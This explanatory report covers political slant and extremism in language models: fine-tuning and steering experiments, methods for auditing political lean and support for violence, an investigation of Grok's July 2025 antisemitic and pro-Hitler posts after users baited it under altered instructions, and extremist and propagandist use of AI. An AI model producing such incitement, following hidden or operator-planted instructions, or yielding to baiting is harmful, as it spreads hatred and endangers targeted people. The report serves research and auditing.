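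Freezing those neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread to other topics by 20% on average. This supports the idea of shared machinery, but most of the spread still occurred with the neurons frozen, so they account for only part of it.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a single direction for party allegiance in the internal numbers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. When asked directly, the model named the author's party correctly 64.4% of the time. A simple classifier that used the model's internal numbers did much better. Given a random tweet from each party, it scored the Republican's tweet as more Republican 94.5% of the time. The model therefore holds much more information about party than its direct answers show.

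Tam then pushed the model's internal numbers along this direction while it was writing. When pushed left, the model completed a sentence about public health insurance for all by praising the policy's fairness. When pushed right, it predicted a nightmare for taxpayers and attributed an apparently invented quotation to a real Republican congressman. Its answers to some questions with no party content also changed. Asked where a user should move, it listed places such as Portland and Seattle when pushed left, and places such as Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right. Its advice about cars and home energy did not change.

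This selective pattern resembles the effect of fine-tuning on GPT-4.1, which changed the model's answers about politics and taste but not about hobbies. In Tam's work, however, control over the model was far from complete. In two of Tam's five political examples, pushing the model right produced answers that are not typical Republican positions. One opposed repealing Obamacare, and the other defended enlarging the Supreme Court. Removing the direction altogether still left some answers with a political lean.

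Tam found a partisan direction in one small model but did not fine-tune the model, so the experiment does not show that training on partisan text moves a model along that direction. Someone could test this by fine-tuning Llama on the economics answers and measuring whether its internal numbers shift along the direction found using the tweets.

### From an extreme view to incitement

The political shift appeared in answers to ordinary questions, so users could encounter it without looking for it. Most of the extreme answers, however, came in response to questions designed to elicit them, including requests for the strongest case for an extreme position. These answers show what the altered models will write when prompted this way, but not how often an ordinary user would see extreme content. Betley and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could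 do in practice.

These experiments also don't show whether the political effect is stronger or weaker in current models. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and does not write out its reasoning before answering. Reasoning might help a model notice and reject an extreme premise, but emergent misalignment also occurs in reasoning models, and Betley and colleagues found it more often in more capable models.

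A high extremity score doesn't measure incitement either. The scoring guide for hard-left answers counts excusing past atrocities, demonising landlords and dismissing free speech as well as advocating violence, so a model could score near the maximum without urging anyone to do anything. For example, the copy trained on workplace advice praised disruptive direct action against fascists as essential to successful resistance. That answer approves of a tactic in general but doesn't call for a particular act, and no legal test for incitement would obviously cover it.

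Models may learn to urge people to act from a different feature of the training text. Graham and colleagues trained another copy of the model on marketing text for food supplements, in which each answer ended by inviting the customer to buy. Asked about a slogan that threatens landlords with execution, this copy declined to dismiss the slogan as a joke, attacked landlords as a class and then invited the user to join a housing reading group. This is a single answer, and a reading group is harmless, but the answer suggests that a sales technique can carry over into politics. A model that had also learned to justify violence might end its answers with a more dangerous invitation.

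## Testing a model for political tilt and support for violence

The extremity score that Graham and colleagues used combined support for violence with other extreme views. An auditor, who might work for a developer, a platform or a regulator, needs to measure separately whether a model's political leaning has shifted and whether it has become more likely to support violence. None of the tests below measures both well, but together they cover most of the audit procedure.

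### Fixing the baseline

The baseline for a fine-tuned model is the same model before fine-tuning, preferably along with a second copy fine-tuned on harmless text. The baseline for a deployed chatbot is usually its previous version. The auditor should record the exact version, the system prompt, whether web search was on and how much reasoning the model could do before answering, because any of these can change the results.

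The system prompt greatly affected how often Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes tests with clearly harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. The model's responses were harmless 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time with the prompt from Anthropic's consumer website. A test of the website is therefore weak evidence about a product that another company builds on the same model with its own instructions.

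Reasoning settings can matter as much. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, measured whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas. According to *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a summary of the work, the model under test argues with a second model that plays a user, and a third judges whether each message attempts persuasion. The 600 topics range from the merits of cake to kidnapping for ransom. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), the same team tested newer models. On plainly harmful topics, Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion about 90% of the time with low reasoning and about 25% with high reasoning, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both settings. The rates for successive Gemini Pro releases rose and fell without a trend, so a good result for one version may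 not hold for the next.

It also helps to write the analysis plan before collecting data, so that nobody can later choose whichever score looks most striking. For example, *Poli-Bias* (2026), an audit of models' biases about international conflicts, fixed the plan for its human ratings in advance and ran exact, unchanging versions of each model.

### Matched prompts

A matched pair is two prompts with the same request for opposite sides of an issue. In the invented fishing country, an auditor might ask for one persuasive essay for cutting the islanders' quota and another for raising it. Anthropic has published a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, mainly from American politics. A judging model grades whether the two replies are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refused. In 2025, four of the six models tested scored between 94% and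 97% for even-handedness, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. In 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A model can get a perfect score on a test of even-handedness and still incite violence, for example by arguing equally well for sinking mainland boats and for burning islanders' nets.

The auditor should write each question about violence in left-wing, right-wing, religious, separatist and pro-government versions, keeping the act and the degree of provocation the same. Otherwise an apparent difference between ideologies may only reflect different prompts. The auditor should also vary the provocation, from a neutral question to a direct request, and report each level separately, because a leading prompt tests what a model will write on request rather than what it writes without encouragement. When Kowal and colleagues removed two sentences of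 framing and encouragement from their instructions, Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from about 90% to 75%.

The test should also include harmless questions. "Tradwives" are women who promote a traditional homemaking role, often on social media, and much of their content is unrelated to extremism. *Large Language Models May Promote Radicalization via Exposure to Extremist Content* reports an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini to summarise fairly benign material about this community over several turns, varying the prompts systematically (N = 896). Some replies contained potentially radicalising content or connections to more extreme communities, especially when the prompts involved role-play or retrieval. "Potentially radicalising" is a judgment about the text, not a measured effect on readers. An auditor who copies the design should ask the same questions about a community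 without an extremist fringe, such as gardeners, to see how often the judge flags those replies too.

Results also depend on the kind of task. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six chatbots in more than 25,000 conversations designed to resemble ordinary use. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports that the models did best on survey questions and worst when summarising documents, and tended to struggle most with extremist material. JNS, a news agency, lists overall scores ranging from 80 out of 100 for Claude to 21 for Grok. An audit that used only a questionnaire would probably have made all six look better.

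Auditors should also test each prompt in every language the model's users speak. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tend to support the side whose language the prompt uses. Begmuratov, who repeated part of the persuasion test on four open-weight models, observed that small models' safety training was weaker in Uzbek. A native speaker should check that each translation is as provocative as the original, or the auditor may mistake the effect of a clumsy translation for political slant.

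### Requests that a model should not refuse

The auditor must also measure how often the model refuses legitimate requests, because a model that refuses everything will never incite anyone. A court may need a translation of an extremist leaflet, a teacher may ask what a coded slogan means, and a youth worker may want help answering a recruiter's arguments.

Anthropic uses a second set of prompts to test whether the model refuses legitimate requests on sensitive subjects. Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of them without a system prompt and 0.34% with the website's system prompt. That prompt, which removed most of the harmful responses, therefore added about one refusal per 300 legitimate requests. These figures cover all 16 policy areas, so the refusal rate for researchers of extremism could be higher.

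The scoring can reward unhelpfulness. ADL gave higher marks to models that refused an antisemitic request and explained why, which makes sense when the user wants talking points for Holocaust denial. But a refusal would fail a content moderator who needs an accurate summary of an article denying the Holocaust. Tests also need matched legitimate requests across ideologies. If a model will help rebut mainland militants but not islander militants, it has a slant that a test of only harmful requests would miss.

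### Three separate scores

The auditor should score every reply separately for its political lean, whether it justifies violence and whether it calls on anyone to act. These invented replies show why one score cannot replace the other two.

| Invented reply | Lean | Justifies violence | Call to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The islanders' quota is too high, and Parliament should cut it." | Mainland | No | None addressed to the reader |
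| "Write to your MP before the islanders lose their quota." | Islander | No | Lawful |
| "Sinking the trawlers was the only answer left to the islanders." | Islander | Yes | None |
| "Burn the islanders' nets tonight." | Mainland | By implication | Violent |

Researchers can then use the average lean to measure ideological shift, as in the fine-tuning experiments, and calculate rates from the other two scores. They also need to report lean by topic, because strong views in opposite directions can average out and make a model look moderate.

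*XGUARD* (Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known severity scale for extremist output, grading replies to 3,840 prompts from 0 to 4. Level 0 is a refusal or harmless text, level 1 is ambiguous or suspicious, level 2 is passive sympathy for extremist views, level 3 promotes or justifies violence, and level 4 covers recruitment, logistics and planning. The researchers draw the free-speech line between levels 2 and 3, but accept that its position is debatable.

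The ladder helps a safety team decide what to read first, and it gives more information than a label of "safe" or "unsafe". But it cannot detect excessive refusal, because a refusal and a useful, harmless answer both score 0. It also puts an appeal for donations to a terrorist group on the same level as an instruction to attack. The free-speech line does not match every country's law either. For example, level 2 includes praise for extremist figures, which could count as glorification under the British *Terrorism Act 2006*.

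The test covered six open-weight models with roughly seven or eight billion parameters each. The share of prompts that produced extremist content was 97% for Gemma, 83% for DeepSeek, 75% for Vicuna, 71% for Mistral, 58% for Llama 2 and 3% for Llama 3. Every prompt asked for such content, so the percentages measure compliance. The models are also several generations old, but one result is still useful as a warning. Fine-tuning meant to make Llama 2 safer raised its rate from 58% to 95%, so an auditor should repeat the whole test after any attempt to fix a model.

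### Forced choices and assigned personas

A forced-choice item makes the model pick one of several fixed answers, such as "agree" or "disagree" with the claim that the ferry burning was justified. Nobody has to interpret the reply, so thousands of items can be scored quickly. But small changes to the question can move the result. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to seven open-weight models. For Llama-3.1-70B, reordering the answer options moved the average position by 0.10 points or less on each axis, but rewording the prompt moved it by 0.40 on the economic axis and 0.54 on the social one. For a small Mistral model, rewording moved the social average by 1.5 points on a 20-point scale. A shift after training is weak evidence of a political change if it is no larger than the shift from rewording,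 so an auditor should measure both.

That study mainly examined how models answer in character. Each model took the test as 200,000 invented people, first with an ordinary description and then with a political label added. The label "right-authoritarian" moved every model in the expected direction. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, moved 5.55 points to the right on economics and 6.88 points towards authoritarianism. But the label "left-libertarian" also moved three of the four smaller models to the right on economics. Qwen2.5-7B moved further right under that label (2.83 points) than under "right-authoritarian" (1.59 points).

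These figures measure how easily a model can be steered and should not be quoted as the model's own opinions. The same caution applies to a model's agreement with other people's messages. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with no political role generally did not endorse messages containing persuasion techniques, and that models became more polarised when given a political role.

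An audit should take its main result from prompts without a persona. It should also report persona tests separately, since some chatbots adapt to what they know about a user. In the study by Bernardelle and colleagues, persona descriptions related to history tended to shift answers to the left and those related to business to the right, though the descriptions usually had no explicit political label.

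### Judging models and human experts

People are too slow to grade tens of thousands of free-form replies, so language models are used as judges, and their grades are consistent. In the test of even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. However, judges can agree and still be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

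The judge should come from a different developer than the model under test. In XGUARD, Llama 3 was both the main judge and one of the six models tested. Its 3% probably reflects frequent refusals, as the researchers say, but its replies could also contain extremist phrasing that it failed to recognise as the judge. Reply length is another source of error. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to users in a suicidal crisis, the ranking of models was sensitive to reply length.

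Human experts should check a random sample of replies without knowing which model wrote them. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, uses a written rubric to separate a reply that portrays a group as violent from one that reports someone else's claim that the group is violent. Human agreement on whether a text was violent reached 0.84, where 1 is perfect, but fell to 0.71 for the prompts with the most implicit framing. Extra readers are worth paying for on this politely worded text, because it worries people most and agreement on it is lowest.

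MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) graded several judging models against incident labels that two reviewers had assigned independently and then reconciled. For ordered scales, it used quadratic weighted kappa, a measure that penalizes confusing level *i* with level *j* in proportion to (*i* − *j*)². If a harmless reply is rated 0 and a call to attack is rated 4, mistaking the call to attack for a harmless reply carries 16 times the penalty of missing by one level.

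Experts also bring political assumptions to the rubric. ADL's index, for instance, treats hostility to Zionism as a subcategory of antisemitism, a classification many people dispute. Publishing the rubric lets readers with other views rescore the replies.

### Long conversations

A model may answer the first question well but make concessions later. ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) describes chatbot conversations as private, personal and sustained, which lets users test ideas and share grievances out of others' sight. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* recounts an example from the ISD report in which the companion chatbot Nomi gradually conceded a user's complaints about feminism and, after ten exchanges, said it would no longer defend the movement. That reply is not extremist text, but nearly all the longer conversations in *DistressBench* are limited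 to three user messages, and a test that short could have missed the change.

Auditors usually automate the user's side of the conversation. At Anthropic, policy experts describe a persona with aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. When tested without a system prompt, the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 did worse on violent extremism than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5. It was also slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user framed the request as an academic or historical exercise.

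Simulated users may become angry faster than real ones, or in less believable ways. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice describe a benchmark meant to address this. The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are developing it for users at risk of radicalisation. They base the opening messages on open-source research and have the scenarios checked by a panel that includes people who work with those leaving violent extremism. The benchmark will compare AI and human judges, using the experts' ratings as the standard. Windeler and Rice promised results for later in 2026.

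Grading whole conversations is safer than grading each reply, since the *DistressBench* researchers found labels for individual turns unreliable even with clinical guidance.

### What no failures in 500 trials means

Suppose an auditor runs 500 independent trials and finds no call to violence. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

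(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006.

The result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or 6,000 calls to violence per million conversations. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean trials, meaning trials without a call to violence. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 clean trials.

The figure of 6,000 applies to a million conversations like those in the test. If only one real conversation in 1,000 resembles the test prompts, and the others carry no risk, the limit falls to six per million. Auditors need data on real use to estimate that share, and developers seldom publish it.

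Trials are often less independent than they look. Anthropic's test for influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If all 160 conversations were independent and the model never failed, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 1.9%. But if a model tends to fail in all ten conversations of a scenario or in none, the test is closer to 16 independent trials, and the limit is about 17%. The 3,840 prompts in XGUARD likewise combine only eight scenarios with different formats, speakers and purposes.

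An imperfect judge adds further uncertainty. If the judge misses half of all calls to violence, 500 replies with none flagged are consistent with a true rate as high as 1.2%, instead of 0.6%. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it will flag about five replies in 500 from a model that never calls for violence. Experts should read every flagged reply, along with a random sample of the others to estimate how many calls to violence the judge missed.

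Comparing two versions takes many more trials than most audits run. An auditor needs about 12,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.4% at the usual 5% significance level. With 500 replies from each, the expected counts are one and two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

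## Finding out why a deployed chatbot turned extreme

For much of 8 July 2025, the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic abuse and praise for Adolf Hitler on X, the social network where anyone can question it publicly. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, the company that develops Grok. xAI later gave a fairly detailed explanation, but outsiders cannot check most of it because xAI holds the evidence. The episode still shows which records and tests an investigation of a similar failure would need.

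### South African politics in May

Grok had already caused two scandals that year, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). In February, users who asked Grok who the biggest spreader of misinformation was learned from its answers that it had instructions to ignore sources naming Musk or Donald Trump. An xAI engineer confirmed that an employee had made this change, and xAI reversed it.

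In mid-May, Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. It appeared to work normally again the next day. On 15 May, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It later blamed the same change for a reply that questioned how many Jews the Nazis had murdered. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to monitor Grok constantly. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, xAI did not disclose who had made the change or exactly how.

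Grok produced its own version of the instruction when users asked, but chatbots often give made-up explanations of their own behaviour. Such an answer is worth checking, but it isn't evidence until someone confirms it, as the engineer did in February.

### Sixteen hours in July

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over that weekend, xAI added lines to the published system prompt telling Grok to assume that subjective views in the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok's answers became openly partisan. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports one in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

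A second change followed at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. According to xAI's account, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code "upstream" of Grok unexpectedly added old instructions that xAI had stopped using. Upstream code runs before the chatbot writes its reply.

*MechaHitler*, a documentary video from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that users in Poland, where it was already morning, quickly noticed Grok's vulgar political abuse. At about 8 a.m. Pacific time, a troll account with a Jewish-sounding name celebrated the deaths of children in a Texas flood. When users brought Grok into the discussion, it treated the surname as part of a pattern. Others then competed to get worse replies, which included Holocaust denial, approval of Hitler's methods, violent sexual stories about a named commentator, and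 suggestions for breaking into his home. xAI switched off text replies at 3:13 p.m., a little over 16 hours after the update.

Much of this text was extremist because it justified mass murder, and some of it came closer to incitement. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. The screenshots do not show how common such replies were, because users mostly shared the ones praising Hitler. Grok also condemned him that day, sometimes in a follow-up to a reply praising him. The blogger thezvi adds in *No, Grok, No* that a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so even a genuine screenshot may omit part of the request.

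xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July. Late on 11 July it apologised, and said that it had deleted the old code and restructured the system. Yet The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior* found a similar line in the revised prompts, which now required empirical evidence for politically incorrect claims.

### Rival explanations

To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing parts of Grok's instructions to see what changed. They blamed three lines that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok go along with hateful threads when it should have refused, and the underlying language model was not at fault.

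Grok can copy a user's tone. *GrokSet* (2026), a collection of public exchanges with the chatbot, includes one in which a user swears at Grok and gets an equally obscene reply that correctly explains why a dead animal's feet twitch in boiling water. Copying a user's tone therefore doesn't always mean adopting the user's opinions, and xAI's explanation is right only if Grok did both.

Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". He later blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it, PC Gamer reports. He also blamed poor material in the underlying model, and after several hours of trying, he gave up on fixing the problem through the system prompt alone. This is hard to reconcile with xAI's statement that the model was not at fault.

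Solomon Messing, the New York University researcher who worked on the study of Chinese state media, thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. He said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that nobody could be sure without seeing the training data. He spoke before xAI published its explanation, so he was judging the "politically incorrect" line, not the three lines xAI later blamed. thezvi also doubted that the published line could have caused the behavior by itself, and raised the possibility of emergent misalignment from fine-tuning. In June, Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on, and many of the replies were false. It is not publicly known whether xAI had used any of them by July.

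| Explanation | What would test it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | The same model and questions, with and without them | The instructions and xAI's conclusions, but not the test results |
| Baiting by users | Replies to ordinary questions during the same hours | Screenshots and surviving posts |
| The "politically incorrect" line | The same model with only that line removed | The line and the dates of the change |
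| Posts that Grok retrieved from X | The posts fetched for each reply | Almost nothing |
| Training data or fine-tuning | Earlier versions of the model, and the data | Musk's stated plans, but not the data |

The worst posts began within hours of the update, which supports xAI's explanation. Thezvi also relays reports that the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public one did not. If both versions used the same model, this supports xAI's explanation too, because the fault lay in the public version's instructions or in the posts it was reading. But 80,000 Hours describes "decent evidence" that xAI had quietly introduced a new model that weekend, and it is unclear which version used it. Grok's recovery doesn't identify the cause either, because xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, the same week it removed the old instructions.

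The old instructions probably triggered the events of 8 July, in a model that was unusually easy to influence, but they can't explain the partisan answers of the weekend before.

### Tay and Gab's chatbots

Tay is an older case with a simpler cause. Microsoft released the chatbot, which was meant to talk like a teenage girl, on Twitter in 2016. Users baited it into racist and antisemitic statements, and Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours and apologised. Tay predates large language models, and its main attraction was that it learned from people online. A fresh copy would presumably have been harmless until users baited it too.

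CREST cites a February 2024 *Wired* report that chatbots on Gab, a social network popular with extremists, had instructions to deny the Holocaust. The chatbots were doing what their operator wanted, so users did not have to trick them. An investigator who found such an instruction could ask who wrote it instead of continuing to look for a technical fault.

According to xAI, both causes contributed to Grok's July failure. The operator's instructions made Grok follow its users, who supplied much of the hatred. Unlike Gab, xAI says it did not intend the result.

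### A diagnostic order

An investigator should first save the model version and everything the model received for each reply, including instructions from any source. The prompt xAI had published would not have been enough in July, because the old instructions came from other code. The investigator should then start with tests that take little effort and are easy to reverse, changing one thing at a time.

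| Test | If the extreme answers stop | If they continue |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the saved prompts unchanged | They were rare, or something has changed since | The fault is reproducible, and later tests can isolate it |
| Remove the system prompt and all other instructions | The instructions are part of the cause | The cause lies in the conversation, the retrieved text or the model |
| Switch off retrieval | Fetched posts or pages contributed | The conversation, the instructions or the model is enough |
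| Give the previous model the same inputs | The new model is more susceptible | The weakness is older than the new model |
| Retrain without suspect data | That data contributed | Other data or the training method is responsible |

The investigator should replay each prompt many times, because a few runs can easily miss a rare failure. They should also replay each question without the preceding thread. If the chatbot gives extreme answers only with the full thread, other users' posts are part of the cause.

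Removing a chatbot's system prompt can make its answers worse, because the prompt may contain safeguards. The investigator should therefore also test the last prompt that worked well, then remove the suspect lines one at a time and in combination. If either of two lines is enough to cause the fault, the fault will remain if only one is deleted.

A successful fix can also mislead. Suppose tests on two models gave these rates of extreme answers:

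| | Without the old instructions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| New model | 0.2% | 8% |

The instructions add 0.2 percentage points to the previous model's rate and 7.8 to the new model's, so the new model is part of the cause. Deleting the instructions would solve the immediate problem, but another badly chosen instruction might have the same effect. xAI has not published a comparison of this kind, so its ablations do not rule out a weakness in the model.

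**Switching off retrieval.** A week after the July episode, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral story about "MechaHitler" (a name that Grok had used for itself on 8 July) and gave that as the answer. Willison (2025) records xAI's explanation and its fix, which was to instruct Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching for them. The deployed prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) also instructs Grok 4 to reject any inappropriate earlier posts by Grok that appear in its search results. Without such a rule, a chatbot can use its own worst posts as sources for new ones.

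Outsiders can do part of this test themselves by comparing models. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked more than 25 versions of commercial models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about genetics and migration from 0 to 100, using both the public websites and the API, the connection that software developers use. Through the API in November 2025, Grok 3 averaged 30 and Grok 4 averaged 24, but Grok 4 Fast averaged 70 and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75. No other company's model exceeded 45. Since all the versions received the same question through the same kind of connection, the difference probably lies in the models.

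Grok 4's average on the website rose from 33 to 71 in about two weeks, while its API average stayed at about 25. This suggests that the website's instructions or other settings changed. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast still averaged 75 through the API but answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs on the website. Scarso and colleagues interpret these zeros, which came without any reasoning, as a breakdown rather than better judgment. Their study covers one claim and relatively few website runs. It can narrow down where a change happened but not identify what changed.

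Examining the training data comes last because it is expensive and usually only the developer can do it. Comparing copies of the model saved before and after fine-tuning shows whether the problem appeared before or during fine-tuning. Finding antisemitic posts in the data is weak evidence that they caused the problem, since most training sets drawn from the web contain some. Retraining the model without the suspect text and asking it the same questions would give better evidence.

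After the investigation, the saved prompts can be reused to test later updates. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, told The Irish Times (2025) that platforms can avoid such errors through regression testing, or checking for unintended effects whenever the code changes. A former xAI employee told the newspaper that staff were trying to force Grok towards a particular view without enough safety testing. Running even a few hundred provocative threads through the complete system before the July update might have exposed the problem.

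### What governments and xAI have done since

Officials reacted quickly. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, and 20 members of the US Congress demanded an explanation. 404 Media reports that a planned partnership between xAI and the US government did not go ahead after the episode. About a week after the episode, however, the US military announced contracts with four AI companies, including xAI.

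French prosecutors have gone furthest in investigating the extremist posts. When police searched X's Paris office in February 2026, the investigation covered Holocaust denial by Grok as well as sexualised images of women and children, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. In May, the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk had earlier called the inquiry politically motivated. In late August, the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section was still calling for formal proceedings against him, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026).

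The European Commission's investigation of Grok was still open in early December 2026, but it centres on sexual images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published under the Act assessed Grok. She argues that the Act required X to include it. The Commission also fined X 120 million euros in late 2025, but for breaches such as deceptive blue checkmarks rather than for anything Grok wrote (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US government. Neither the French nor the European investigation has yet led to a ruling on Grok's extremist posts.

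xAI now publishes Grok's system prompts and said in July 2025 that it had begun blocking hate speech before Grok posts it. In August 2025 it released a safety report on Grok 4 that included tests by outside evaluators. These measures have not made changes to Grok easy to trace. When Grok's answers on the website shifted in November 2025, Scarso and colleagues found no official documentation, only a post that Musk had shared about an update to the system prompts.

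## How extremists and propagandists use language models

Extremists and propagandists mostly use AI for work they already did without it, such as translating statements, rewriting news and making memes. Researchers have documented many such uses since 2023, though the evidence on extremist groups concerns pictures and video at least as much as text.

### What extremists make with AI

In 2023, analysts at Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to disrupt terrorists online, examined 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and violent extremist online spaces. Its report, *Terrorist Use of Generative AI*, concludes that extremists were mainly using AI to help people create content faster. The 5,000 items alone cannot show how common AI propaganda was, because that would require a count of the human-made propaganda in the same spaces. The organisation also lists six ways extremists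 could exploit generative AI, including personalised propaganda for particular groups, but its analysts did not observe these uses.

Baele's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* collects other early cases. Islamic State supporters used AI to transcribe and translate Arabic statements, al-Qaeda supporters used it to make fake news broadcasts, and 4chan users used it to make racist memes. Baele calls such uses "sporadic and disjointed", with no sign of a coherent strategy. According to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, members of the US House of Representatives learned that Islamic State and al-Qaeda had since held AI workshops for their supporters.

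The broadest comparison is a 2026 report published with the Christchurch Call Foundation, *Artificial Intelligence, Violent Extremism and Nihilistic Violence*. It covers Salafi-jihadists, the extreme right, incels and other violent misogynists, and networks that embrace violence without a clear ideology. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), by two of the report's researchers, Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky, summarises the findings on images and video. All four groups made both with AI, but for different purposes. Jihadists largely avoided gore and human faces, which Salafi Islam forbids depicting, and preferred lions, horses and masked fighters. The extreme right often put mass murderers in cute or comic scenes, such as the Christchurch gunman riding a child's pink bicycle, usually with the victim count printed over the picture. Crude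 AI memes were also widespread in the nihilistic networks.

Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) note that AI-made extremist content can fall below the thresholds of moderators and regulators, who often look for known names, slogans or clear incitement. For example, a picture of a murderer on a bicycle contains no slur, threat or instruction. The concern resembles the fear about incitement hidden in ordinary opinion, except that here the extremist content is presented as a joke. Some of the extreme-right images and videos had many thousands of engagements on platforms such as TikTok, although mocking a video also counts as engagement.

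### A Russian news site before and after AI

The best measurement of what AI adds to a real propaganda campaign comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. A Russian influence operation ran it with invented journalists until the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. At first the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. From 20 September 2023 it used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators left some of the model's notes in the published articles, including one saying that the text favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively, as instructed.

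Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed the 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch as it had in its busier earlier months. The researchers left out the two months just before the switch because output had dropped then, and including them would have exaggerated the increase. They cannot rule out that the operation changed in other ways at the same time, for example by hiring staff.

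The site's subject matter changed too. To measure topic diversity, the researchers used software that estimates how much of each article concerns each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of the article devoted to topic *i*. An article on a single topic scores 0, and the score rises as an article mixes more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But a site that published 28 articles on 28 different topics would still average 0 if each article kept to one topic, so the increase describes individual articles rather than the range of the whole site. The wider choice of sources, now including mainstream American news and translated Russian reports, is better evidence that the range grew. Articles also mentioned crime and guns more often, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

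To test persuasiveness, Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. They asked 880 Americans to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with an article's main claim after reading it. In both periods, readers agreed with the claim much more than people who had not read the article. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The test therefore rules out a large loss of persuasiveness, but not a small one. The copied articles were also a demanding comparison, because professional partisan news writers had written them.

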